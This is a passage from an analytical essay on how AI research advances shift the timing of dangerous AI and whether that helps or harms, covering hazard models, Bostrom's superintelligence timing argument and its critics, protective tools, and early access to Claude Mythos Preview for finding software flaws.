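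Neither formula includes the length of humanity's future, so the amounts stay small even if that future is enormous. A change in the risk of catastrophe, however, affects the expected value of the whole future. If the future is worth a million years at today's level, an extra 1 in 8,100 chance of losing it is an expected loss of more than 120 of those years. For anyone who gives the distant future that much weight, the effect on risk matters far more than the 45 days.

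Ord's two cases assume a known end date. He suggests replacing it with a *hazard curve*, which gives the chance of the end coming at each moment if humanity has survived so far. An advance might move this curve earlier, so that people skip the risk they would have faced in the next δt. If the hazard is now h a year and the future is worth V, the skipped risk is worth hVδt, and the total change becomes

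**(hV − v₀)δt**

For state risk, with h at 0.1% a year, the result is positive whenever the future is worth more than 1,000 years at today's level. For transition risk, people still face all the danger, only sooner, so the result is again −v₀δt.

Ord also allows for mixtures, in which part of the hazard depends on calendar time and part depends on progress. The risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes depends on calendar time. He puts the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 1,000 per century, so gaining protection from it five days earlier would have less than a 1 in 7 million chance of saving humanity. Because that chance is so small, a case for hurrying has to rest on dangers that people create.

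All of this is about advancing every kind of progress at once, including moral and institutional progress, whereas the team's paper advances only AI. Ord warns that if advancing everything is bad but advancing some parts is good, advancing the other parts is probably even worse than advancing everything. So evidence that progress in general has been good for people doesn't show that five extra days of AI progress would be good for them.

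### Getting through dangerous levels faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give the most developed argument that faster progress makes survival more likely. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. Adding up the hazard over all future time gives the cumulative risk X, and the chance that humanity never suffers an existential catastrophe is e^(−X). They then count by level of technology instead of by date:

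**X = ∫ hazard(A) / (dA/dt) dA**

Each level adds its yearly hazard, multiplied by the years people spend there, to the total hazard X. If people spend eight years instead of ten at a level with a 1% yearly hazard, that level adds 0.08 to X instead of 0.1. Faster progress therefore lowers the total, though it may raise the risk in the next few years by bringing a more dangerous level closer. If progress stops for good at a level with any hazard, catastrophe is certain eventually. If the hazard never falls fast enough, X is infinite, and a temporary acceleration makes no difference to whether humanity survives in the end.

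A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about an early version of this work, doubted the model's results at both extremes of growth. If growth stopped for 1,000 years, the commenter expected the hazard to fall nearly to zero, because nobody would be inventing dangerous new technologies. If all the remaining growth happened in an instant, the commenter expected a lot of risk, but the model implied almost none. The objection is fair, because that early model included state risk but not transition risk.

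Even with state risk alone, the result applies only when people pass through some levels faster and none more slowly. The safety team's case doesn't meet that condition, because its head start shrinks over time, making progress faster at first and slower afterwards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the effect of such a change ambiguous. By the earlier calculation, people spend 18 fewer days with AI at about its present level and 13 more days with the systems between that level and the threshold. If those later systems are more than about 1.4 times as dangerous per day as present AI, state risk before the threshold rises, even though the threshold comes five days sooner.

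#### What policy does

The result also changes once governments can make technology safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner first suppose that policy tightens on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances. In their example, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, X is infinite and nobody survives in the long run, because technology advances too fast for the scheduled policy to keep the risk down. The same might happen with a law that takes 33 months to pass.

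In the next version of the model, a planner sets policy and can give up some consumption to buy safety. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety. Risk can therefore rise at first and fall later, and faster growth brings the safer period closer. Expecting faster growth also makes survival more valuable, which justifies spending more on safety even before the growth arrives. This result doesn't require the planner to care much about the distant future, but it does require the planner to choose well, and nobody is choosing AI policy for the world in this way.

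The model of transition risk makes the hazard depend on the speed of progress as well as the level of technology, A, with the hazard proportional to (dA/dt)^ζ. If policy depends only on the level of technology, going 20% faster throughout multiplies cumulative risk by 1.2^(ζ−1). When ζ is zero, speed doesn't affect the hazard, and cumulative risk falls by 17% because less time is spent at each level. When ζ is one, each year is 20% more dangerous but there are proportionally fewer years, so cumulative risk stays the same. When ζ is two, cumulative risk rises by 20%. Values above one describe experiments that are more dangerous when people run many at once than when they run them in sequence. If laboratories have less time to learn from one model before training the next, ζ for AI could well be above one, though nobody has measured it.

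Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) reprints the abstract of a later version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 paper. In the later version, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high, which is a reason not to assume that the slowest progress is the safest. But the 2024 result is for a "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up vaccines and safety technology along with everything else. A training method for AI models isn't sector-neutral unless the gain in AI quickly spreads to the other sectors.

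### Hurrying first and waiting afterwards

These models don't count ordinary deaths as catastrophes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes those deaths central by considering only people who are alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. He leaves future generations for later work.

Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, goes well, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. An average life would then last about 1,400 more years. If launching it today would kill everyone with probability p, launching still lengthens the average life as long as

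**(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40**

which holds for any p below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Launching later may be better still, because safety research reduces p by some percentage each year. Meanwhile people keep dying, at a rate of 1/40 a year in the model. The average life is longest if developers launch when the risk has fallen to

**(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)**

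where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. If the risk shrinks by 10% a year, the formula gives 19%. The table shows some of Bostrom's waiting times.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk of 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
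| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves very fast, people soon finish most of the work, and if it barely improves, waiting achieves little. Bostrom also tries versions in which people care less about distant years, or value extra years less once they have had many. These changes usually lengthen the wait, but it gets shorter if life after superintelligence is also much better.

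For a shift of a few days, the death rate of 1/40 a year is too high. It gives the right average lifespan but spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. In the earlier example, arriving five days sooner added 1 in 7,300 to the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's modelled rate makes this look worthwhile because about 1 in 2,900 people would die during those five days, but at the actual rate about 1 in 9,600 would die, so the added risk is larger than the benefit. With the actual rate in the formula above, developers would wait until the risk was about 6% instead of 19%.

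#### Why the pause comes late

Bostrom's fuller model separates the years before anyone can build superintelligence from a pause afterwards, when developers have the system but haven't fully deployed it. Like Larsen and colleagues, he expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the real system. In one scenario, the risk falls by 5% a year for the five years before the capability exists, a total drop of 23%. During the pause, it falls at a rate of 70% a year for almost four months, 25% a year for the next twelve, and more slowly after that. The first sixteen months of the pause remove 48% of the remaining risk.

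This difference explains Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If people can't avoid dying while they wait, they should wait when it improves safety most. In the same scenario, with an initial risk of 20% or 50%, the best plan is to skip the five early years and then pause for about sixteen months. With an initial risk of 80%, it is better to use all five years and then pause for a little over two years.

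Bostrom also adds safety tests, so developers no longer have to choose a launch date in advance. They launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Publishing the team's method would help with the hurrying but not with the pause, because every company would get the method and none would gain a larger lead to use for safety. Bostrom thinks the front-runner's lead is a few months, and the pauses of 2026 lasted weeks. If competition would prevent the long pause, nothing would replace the five lost days of early safety work. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he lists many ways a badly run pause could do harm, such as moving the work to less careful developers.

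### Objections to Bostrom's model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and that this choice protects him from criticism. Häggström expects Bostrom to answer that he was only working out what one perspective implies, but argues that a researcher is responsible for what he chooses to publish first. He also thinks that most people would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life, and that telling them they are confused about their own interests would be paternalistic. Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

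Oliver Habryka, Christiano's critic in the argument over ChatGPT, made a related point in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Jan Kulveit added that people alive now want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of healthy years leaves out those wishes.

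Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may deserve some weight among other views, so its implications are worth knowing. He agreed that concern for children favours waiting, but said that concern for parents favours hurrying. In his view, the wish that the world shouldn't end belongs in the analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside. It is reasonable for a philosopher to separate the questions this way, but doing so leaves out much of what a team deciding whether to publish would want to know.

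One commenter measured the effect of this omission by rebuilding the simplest model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to eleven years. These people could still expect about 1,000 more years of life. So a modest concern for the future is enough to overturn the case for hurrying, at least where safety research keeps making progress.

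Other critics said that superintelligence isn't the only way to live longer. Bostrom does consider what happens if death rates fall without it. With an initial risk of 50%, the best pause in the scenario above would grow from sixteen months to more than six years if death rates dropped to 1 in 1,400 a year once the capability existed. But a critic pointed out that he never estimates how likely such medical progress is, although he models the pace of safety research in detail. Several people also asked about cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

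Bostrom agreed that progress in either cryonics or research on ageing would justify a slower approach to superintelligence. He thought there was a decent chance that cryonic preservation already works, but said that hardly anyone uses it and that the social obstacles are formidable. He considered research on ageing slow, though he thought AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He took this as another reason to pause as late as possible. It could also be a reason to delay the last step for longer than his main results suggest.

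### What to find out before judging a shift

Besides the number of days, each way of judging whether the shift raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe requires estimates unrelated to the team's method.

| Way of judging the shift | What one has to estimate |
|---|---|
| State and transition risk | The yearly danger that AI would end, and how much risk a year of calendar-bound preparation removes |
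| Ord's formulas | Whether the end of humanity would also come earlier, and how much better life will be by then |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model | How dangerous AI is at each level, whether speed itself adds danger, and whether policy follows technology or the calendar |
| Bostrom's model | Current death rates, the risk at launch, the pace of safety work before and after the capability exists, and whether developers would pause |

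For small shifts, all these effects are roughly proportional to the number of days. A three-month shift does about 18 times as much good or harm as a five-day shift, but the extra length doesn't change whether the effect is good or bad unless the shift crosses a fixed date, such as the start of a law. More precise estimates of the lead or the pass-through therefore won't help the team work out whether an earlier threshold is good or bad. In the first example, that depended on whether more than a tenth of the preparation was calendar-bound, so the team would learn more by finding out what has to happen before the safety work can proceed.

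## Valuing a protective capability that arrives before the danger it answers

Some capabilities are worth bringing forward because they protect people directly. AI could find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them, or screen orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from buying the parts of a pandemic virus. It could check whether countries are complying with a treaty, which might allow agreements that countries now avoid because they distrust each other. It could also automate alignment research.

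In March 2025, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that many more people worried about existential risk should work on speeding up such tools. In their view, even a small, temporary speedup can matter, because it can change which of two capabilities comes first. Suppose that in May attackers will get an AI that finds software flaws, and in June defenders will get one that repairs them. If extra work makes the repair tool ready in April, defenders have a month to prepare. A year later the tool may be no better than it would have been anyway, but it will still have prevented damage in May.

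Fist, Burga and Hwang make a similar case to American policymakers in *Preparing for Launch*. They point out that AI improves fastest where training data is plentiful, so a government that supplies data for defensive work could change the order in which capabilities arrive.

The lead helps only if it lasts until the danger arrives. If the repair tool comes three months early in 2027 and attackers don't get their tool until 2029, the lead may have disappeared by then. Software is a partial exception, because a flaw that someone repairs in 2027 is still repaired in 2029.

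### A model of the exposed months

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't put numbers on their argument, but a simple model can. Let the gap be the protective date minus the dangerous date, in months. If the gap is positive, people are exposed for that long. If it is negative, protection came first and they aren't exposed at all. Since nobody knows the dates, treat the gap as normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

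**chance that protection comes first = Φ(−μ/σ)**

**expected exposure = μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × φ(μ/σ)**

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point.

Suppose protection arrives on average 3 months after the danger, with a standard deviation of 12 months. Bringing protection forward by three months reduces that average delay to zero. The chance that protection comes first rises from 40% to 50%, and the expected time exposed to the danger without protection falls from 6.4 months to 4.8. If each exposed month carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe, the total risk falls by about 0.33 percentage points. All these inputs are illustrative.

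Little of this benefit comes from changing whether the protection or the danger arrives first. In half of all cases, the danger still comes first but people are exposed for three months less, which accounts for 1.5 of the 1.65 months saved. The advance has only a 10% chance of reversing the order, and those cases contribute the other 0.15 months. So if risk builds up steadily, getting protection sooner is well worth it even when it arrives after the danger. The order matters much more if most of the harm comes at once, for instance because attackers strike within days of getting the new capability. If being caught unprotected carried a one-time 5% risk, raising the chance that protection comes first by ten percentage points would reduce the overall risk by half a percentage point.

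The next table shows the effect of a three-month advance for different expected gaps, with the same standard deviation and monthly risk.

| Mean gap before the advance | Chance that protection comes first | Expected exposure | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 months | 84% → 89% | 1.0 → 0.6 months | 0.08 points |
| 3 months | 40% → 50% | 6.4 → 4.8 months | 0.33 points |
| 12 months | 16% → 23% | 13.0 → 10.6 months | 0.49 points |
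| 24 months | 2% → 4% | 24.1 → 21.2 months | 0.58 points |

A funder who wants protection to arrive before the danger should look for tools likely to arrive at about the same time as the danger, while one who wants to reduce exposure should prefer tools expected long after it. Better knowledge of the dates makes the first strategy far more effective. If a tool is expected 3 months after the danger, with a standard deviation of only 3 months, the same 3-month advance raises its chance of coming first from 16% to 50%.

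### Waiting for people to use it

The protective date is when people are protected, which may be long after the tool exists. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) makes this distinction for decisions about releasing AI models, and recommends stating which protections can be in use, and by when, before claiming that a restriction gains time.

If adoption takes nine months, the mean gap grows from 3 months to 12 and expected exposure doubles. Each month of advance is then worth more, as the table shows, but only if adoption also starts earlier. A hospital that can't buy new software until its next budget gains nothing from a tool that is ready three months sooner. If users adopt the capability only one month earlier instead of three, the risk removed falls from 0.49 points to 0.17.

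Getting a protective tool adopted three months faster is worth as much as finishing it three months earlier, and may be easier. The obstacles to adoption differ from tool to tool. DNA screening does little good while buyers can go to a supplier that doesn't screen, and every country that signs a treaty has to trust the tool its inspectors use.

### Three months as a difference in capability

Months of lead can also be converted into the length of task that AI can handle. If that length doubles every D months, an advance of m months multiplies it by

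**2^(m/D)**

By recent estimates, the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months, so in three months it grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7. If today's best AI can complete tasks that take an expert ten hours, the best AI in three months should complete tasks that take an expert about 17 hours. Developers of a protective tool can gain this much by preparing the data and software in advance, so that the tool can use a new model on the day it comes out instead of three months later.

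The factor is fairly robust to errors in METR's measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would keep the factor between 1.6 and 1.8. The task lengths could be 2.3 times too long or too short, but that error cancels out when one compares two dates. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

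Naam's doubts about the benchmark matter more. If the doubling time for real research tasks is eight months, three months of progress amounts to a factor of only 1.3. Even if the factor of 1.7 is correct, defenders won't necessarily find 1.7 times as many flaws.

### When the tool brings the danger closer

A protective tool may also speed up AI in general. Forethought thinks this is a small concern for a tool like an automated negotiator, which contributes little to AI research. It might attract investment to AI, but it might also draw talented people away from work that advances AI faster.

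Suppose a tool brings protection forward by three months and has the same side effect as the safety team's paper, so dangerous AI arrives five days sooner. The gap then improves by five fewer days, which lowers the benefit by about 0.02 percentage points. Under the earlier assumption that a year of preparation removes one point of risk, losing five days of preparation lowers it by another 0.01. The net benefit is still about 0.30 points. If the danger came forward by about seven weeks instead, these two reductions would cancel the benefit.

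Automated alignment research is the hardest case, because an AI that can do it can probably do much other AI research. If both kinds of research arrive three months early, the gap between them is unchanged and everyone has three months less to prepare. The advance helps only if companies use the new capability for alignment first. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore suggest persuading the people who allocate computing power to favour protective work. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* adds that governments could offer prizes, or promise in advance to buy protective tools that meet a set standard. It also warns that others might adapt a permitted model for a prohibited use.

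Attackers and defenders can use the same AI model on software flaws. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a race on each flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or compare the patched software with the old version to see what changed. Because the attacker has fewer steps, a better model helps defenders little if both sides get it on the same day. In the simulations, attacks become about a quarter more frequent as both sides move from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. If attackers stay one model behind, attacks fall back by about a quarter.

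The best head start for defenders in these simulations is 12 weeks when there is one flaw to fix and 24 weeks when there are two. These exact lengths deserve little weight because Landolt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities using a panel of AI systems playing security experts, and chose the penalty for delaying a release themselves. The finding that defenders gain more from a head start than from a better model for everyone is more dependable, since it follows from the extra steps in the defender's work.

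### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at finding software flaws and writing working exploits, so Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave defenders a head start. Through Project Glasswing, about 50 organisations received the model for defensive work, and many had been using it for several weeks when Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April 2026. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

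The length of the lead this gave them depends on the comparison. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published on 30 April, only 23 days after the announcement. A second developer's model scored 71.4% on expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. But *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites an exploit-writing test on which Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and OpenAI's strongest model at the time scored 40.7. On cyber tasks, the best Chinese models performed similarly to American models released four to seven months earlier. Even when a rival developer's model has the same capability, attackers don't immediately get it, because developers restrict the riskiest cyber uses.

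Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an earlier model had helped it find in a previous version. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports a total of at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds between April and July. That figure comes from Anthropic's survey of a limited number of partners, so outsiders can't readily check it.

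#### Finding flaws and fixing them

Repairs came much more slowly, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of such projects, who had patched 75 of them. Most of the usual 90 days for a fix remained, but some maintainers were already asking the company to slow down. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details.

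The backlog then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger at the start of November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in two months and recorded 15 more fixes. Duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 over the same period, which suggests that other people were finding many of the same flaws. Maintainers of the widely used program curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities.

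These figures understate what the programme achieved. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the ledger covers only the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported itself, so it leaves out any repairs that Microsoft or Cisco quietly makes to its own products. VulnCheck also found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Attackers had used only two of the 442. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but it is also what one would expect if defenders had repaired the flaws in time.

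#### Did attacks fall?

Mosk's study comes closest to measuring the effect of early access. He compared 13 large companies that had the model with Chinese companies that Anthropic's rules excluded. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese companies, and he found no sign that they took longer to fix reported flaws. But he could measure this only for flaws that had become public, and Anthropic's partners had found far more than they had disclosed.

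The share of these companies' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds because the companies disclosed many more flaws that nobody was attacking. Attackers exploited about as many flaws as before, roughly six or seven a month within three months of disclosure. These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks, but they do rule out a doubling. Any benefit may come later, since attackers had probably prepared most of the exploits they used between April and September before the programme began.

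Early access also changed which software independent researchers worked on. These researchers earn rewards for reporting flaws, and those who had specialised in the 13 companies' software now had to compete with Mythos Preview. Mosk estimates that a researcher who had worked only on that software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. Part of the decline may have started earlier. If early access caused the rest, the work that the model displaced went into protecting other companies' software.

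Organisations that only use the software don't benefit until they install the fixes, and Mosk couldn't observe when they did. Landolt and colleagues assume that a patch takes 63 days to reach everyone, based on an industry average. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the defensive benefits of AI go to those who can obtain, afford and operate the best systems. A small company with old software and no security staff may be worse off for a while, because attackers can study each patch it hasn't installed to find the flaw.

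## Assembling the estimate and checking it for errors

The safety team, or anyone with a similar decision to make, can put the estimate together in six steps:

1. Choose the threshold and describe what would happen without the work, including what the people doing it would do instead.
2. Estimate the lead, M, and report separately the chance that nobody else would ever find the idea.
3. Multiply the lead by the research speed-up, s, to get the software shift, L. If the work mainly attracts money, convert dollars into weeks instead.
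4. Multiply the software shift by the pass-through, w, for a threshold at that distance. The result is the field shift.
5. Find out which preparations keep to the calendar, and whether the shift crosses any fixed date.
6. Value the days lost and gained according to when they fall, then add any change in the risk of catastrophe and the direct benefits of the work.

The team got a field shift of five days using a single value for each input. It doesn't know any of those inputs well, so it should also check how the result changes when they vary.

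### Ranges instead of single values

Suppose the lead could be anything from 1 to 24 months, the research speed-up from 1% to 25%, and the pass-through from 0.05 to 0.5. The pass-through of 0.5 is Christiano's guess that half of a head start survives. The 0.05 is roughly the fraction of a head start that remains after three years if research inputs double every year and progress doubles with them.

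Suppose also that every doubling within a range is equally likely (a log-uniform distribution), so a lead of 1 to 2 months is as likely as one of 12 to 24. If the three inputs are independent, the results are as follows.

| Result | Field shift |
|---|---|
| Smallest possible | 22 minutes |
| One result in twenty is below | 2.5 hours |
| Median | 1.2 days |
| Mean | 3.2 days |
| One result in twenty is above | 13 days |
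| Largest possible | 3 months |

The team's estimate of five days is larger than about five sixths of these results, mainly because its 25% speed-up is at the top of the range.

The mean exceeds the median because a result can be at most 1.2 days below the median but almost three months above it. The largest tenth of the results, those over about eight days, account for just over half of the mean. If harm is proportional to the number of days, the mean is the right figure for the expected harm, even though about three quarters of the results are smaller. The mean also depends heavily on how probability is spread within the ranges. It would be nearly 14 days if every value were equally likely, instead of every doubling being equally likely.

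On a logarithmic scale, the lead and the speed-up each account for about 40% of the spread, and the pass-through accounts for the other 20%. A team with a week to improve its estimate should therefore research its rivals and test how much the method helps before refining its figure for software's share of progress.

The estimate also depends on whether the inputs are independent. When they are, a long lead often comes with a small speed-up, and the two partly cancel. They cancel less if high values tend to occur together. In the extreme case, where all three inputs rise and fall together, the median is still 1.2 days but the mean rises to more than ten days. A team that overrates its own method can create a similar correlation, since it will probably set both the lead and the speed-up too high. A large and obvious gain has the opposite effect, because it attracts rivals and shortens the lead.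 If the lead always fell as the speed-up rose, the field shift would stay between about nine hours and four days.

### Does everyone's share add up?

Suppose 10,000 comparable researchers produce a year of software progress between them. The average share is 53 minutes of progress per researcher. Someone who claims that a year of their work put software one month ahead is therefore claiming about 830 times the average researcher's contribution.

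The check should use the software shift, because the average researcher's contribution shrinks in the same way as anyone else's. The team's figures look high by this standard. Making 10,000 people 25% faster for six months is worth 1,250 years of an average researcher's work. If ten people spent a year developing the method, each contributed 125 times as much as an average researcher. With mid-range values of a 5% speed-up and a lead of about five months, the multiple falls to about 20.

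Christiano's estimate of his own effect is more modest. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he guesses that from 2017 to 2020 he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten, and that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent. Over four years, 0.3% is about four days, which matches his own estimate of a "few days". A 0.3% speedup would make him 30 times as productive as the average person in a field of 10,000, and the multiple would be lower because the field was smaller then. He thinks people should expect safety research to do little to advance capabilities by accident, because few people do it and they aren't trying to speed AI up, though he accepts that the details of a particular case can overturn this.

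A claim that someone's effect is hundreds of times the average can still be right. Some ideas are worth far more than others, and a few people influence how thousands of others work or where billions of dollars go. Individual effects also don't always add up to the total. They add up to less when people are easy to replace, but they can also add up to more. A commenter on Christiano's post gave the example of two founders, neither of whom would have started their company without the other. Each can truthfully claim the whole company, so their claims add up to twice its effect. Whoever claims a large multiple should be able to say which of these explanations applies.

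#### Three to five months from one laboratory

In a 2023 forum discussion, a commenter guessed that over the previous nine months Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI three to five months closer. That would attribute between a third and just over half of the field's progress in those nine months to one company. If Anthropic had 200 researchers in a field of 10,000, they would have had to be 17 to 28 times as productive as the field's average.

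That isn't absurd, but the commenter's guess rested mainly on the idea that competition from Anthropic had made OpenAI release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier, not on Anthropic's own research. It is therefore better to compare the guess with estimates of the effect of those releases. Christiano estimated the effect of never releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks, and Habryka's overall figure was closer to 8 to 16 weeks. The guess of three to five months is 13 to 22 weeks. Releasing ChatGPT somewhat early should have had a smaller effect than releasing it at all, so most of the claimed months would have to come from GPT-4.

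Another participant objected that it was a big leap to infer from a product arriving some months early that transformative AI would arrive equally early. The commenter replied that the product's lead was a lower bound on transformative AI's lead, because AI speeds up AI research and early products attract money and talent. But such feedback normally preserves a lead at best. For transformative AI's lead to be larger than the product's, one of the exceptions would have to apply, such as a lasting change in how companies compete.

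At the other extreme, Holden Karnofsky considered what would happen if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He expected only "a slight slowing down", because the remaining companies would take most of the investment and much of the talent. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and his wife co-founded it, so he has a large financial interest in the answer. Neither he nor the commenter gave a calculation, but they seem to disagree mainly about how quickly others fill a gap, which the lead also depends on.

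### Published calculations

Three papers from late 2026 connect research effort to arrival dates or to risk. Of these, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) is the closest in structure to the team's estimate. It calculates how the arrival date changes when a laboratory changes the share it devotes to research, and then how much risk each month adds or removes. In its calibration, a laboratory that devotes 50% to research arrives after 18 months, and one that devotes 25% arrives after 22.1 months. Raising the share from 50% to 51% brings arrival forward by 0.11 months, or about three days.

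An extra point is a 2% increase in research. If progress were proportional to research, that would bring the date forward by about 0.35 months. The estimate is 0.11 months, so roughly a third of the extra effort turns into an earlier date. The paper doesn't make this comparison, but the fraction is within the team's range for the pass-through. The figure for one point can't be scaled up to a large change. Twenty-five points at 0.11 months each would come to less than three months, whereas halving research causes a delay of just over four.

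In the paper's model, the extra research continues until arrival, while in the team's method the field moves faster only until a rival publishes. The team would still have to estimate the lead to use the model. The last step is similar in both, a comparison of extra time for safety research with longer exposure to danger.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) divides a laboratory's computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, so any increase in safety research's share has to come from one of the other two. A safety project therefore delays AI if its computing power comes from capability research, but it needn't change the pace of research if the computing power comes from customers.

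*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) works out what follows from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and states that its numbers "are not estimates". At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating coding to outperforming top experts, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the probability would fall to about 40%.

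Research becomes 28 times as fast over those 18 months. Better models account for a factor of ten, and growing compute accounts for the remaining factor of 2.8. If the compute arrived on a fixed schedule, the general rule for washing out implies that a lead at the start would keep about 35% of its length by the end. Under the team's assumptions, it would keep 54% over the same period. All three papers use an 18-month period, so any agreement between them is weak evidence that the period is right.

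### Common errors

Most of the mistakes in these calculations leave a visible sign in the answer or in the way someone explains it.

| Error | How it shows | In the team's example |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the lead as the field shift | The threshold moves by as many months as the capability did | Six months instead of five days |
| Treating a temporary speed-up as permanent | The answer keeps growing as the threshold gets further away | 7.2 months of research time saved instead of 1.2 |
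| Counting the same investment twice | The weights add up to more than one, with no feedback or fixed deadline to explain it | Adding weeks for new investment to Christiano's half, which already includes it |
| Using today's pass-through for a distant threshold | Changing the threshold date doesn't change the answer | 18 days instead of five |
| Ignoring what the work displaced | Without the work, its authors apparently do nothing | Leaving out ten people's next-best project |
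| Valuing all months alike | Each day has the same value, whenever it falls | Five days lost, when the answer could be 22 gained or 50 lost |

The size of the displacement error depends on what the ten people would have done otherwise. A year of average research from them would have put software about nine hours ahead, which hardly matters beside 1.5 months. But if they would have developed another method just as useful, funding this one does not change the date. Their alternative work no longer affects the decision to publish once the method exists, so it matters more to funders and to people choosing jobs. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the same point about a whole company, writing that to imagine the world without Anthropic, one has to imagine what all its present staff would be doing instead.

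The last error is easy to make because a month sounds like a fixed amount. In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, AI moves through the upper half of its capability range in the last three of the 18 months, so a month near the end includes far more change than a month near the beginning. Christiano defended his early work by arguing that moving a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did little harm, because so little work to reduce AI risk was happening each week in 2018.

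### What to measure next

The team can test the speed-up directly by assigning the method at random to half of its new projects and comparing how long they take. It could then ask a few outside groups to do the same. Ten or twenty projects wouldn't distinguish a 5% speed-up from an 8% one, but they might show whether 25% is believable. The team's record of shelved ideas is probably the best evidence about the lead that it can get without asking rivals.

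Good measurements of how much AI already speeds up research would improve estimates, because the speedup affects both the distance to the threshold and how well feedback protects a lead. Current figures vary widely. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimate that AI makes coding twice as fast. It also mentions a METR study that found a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain.

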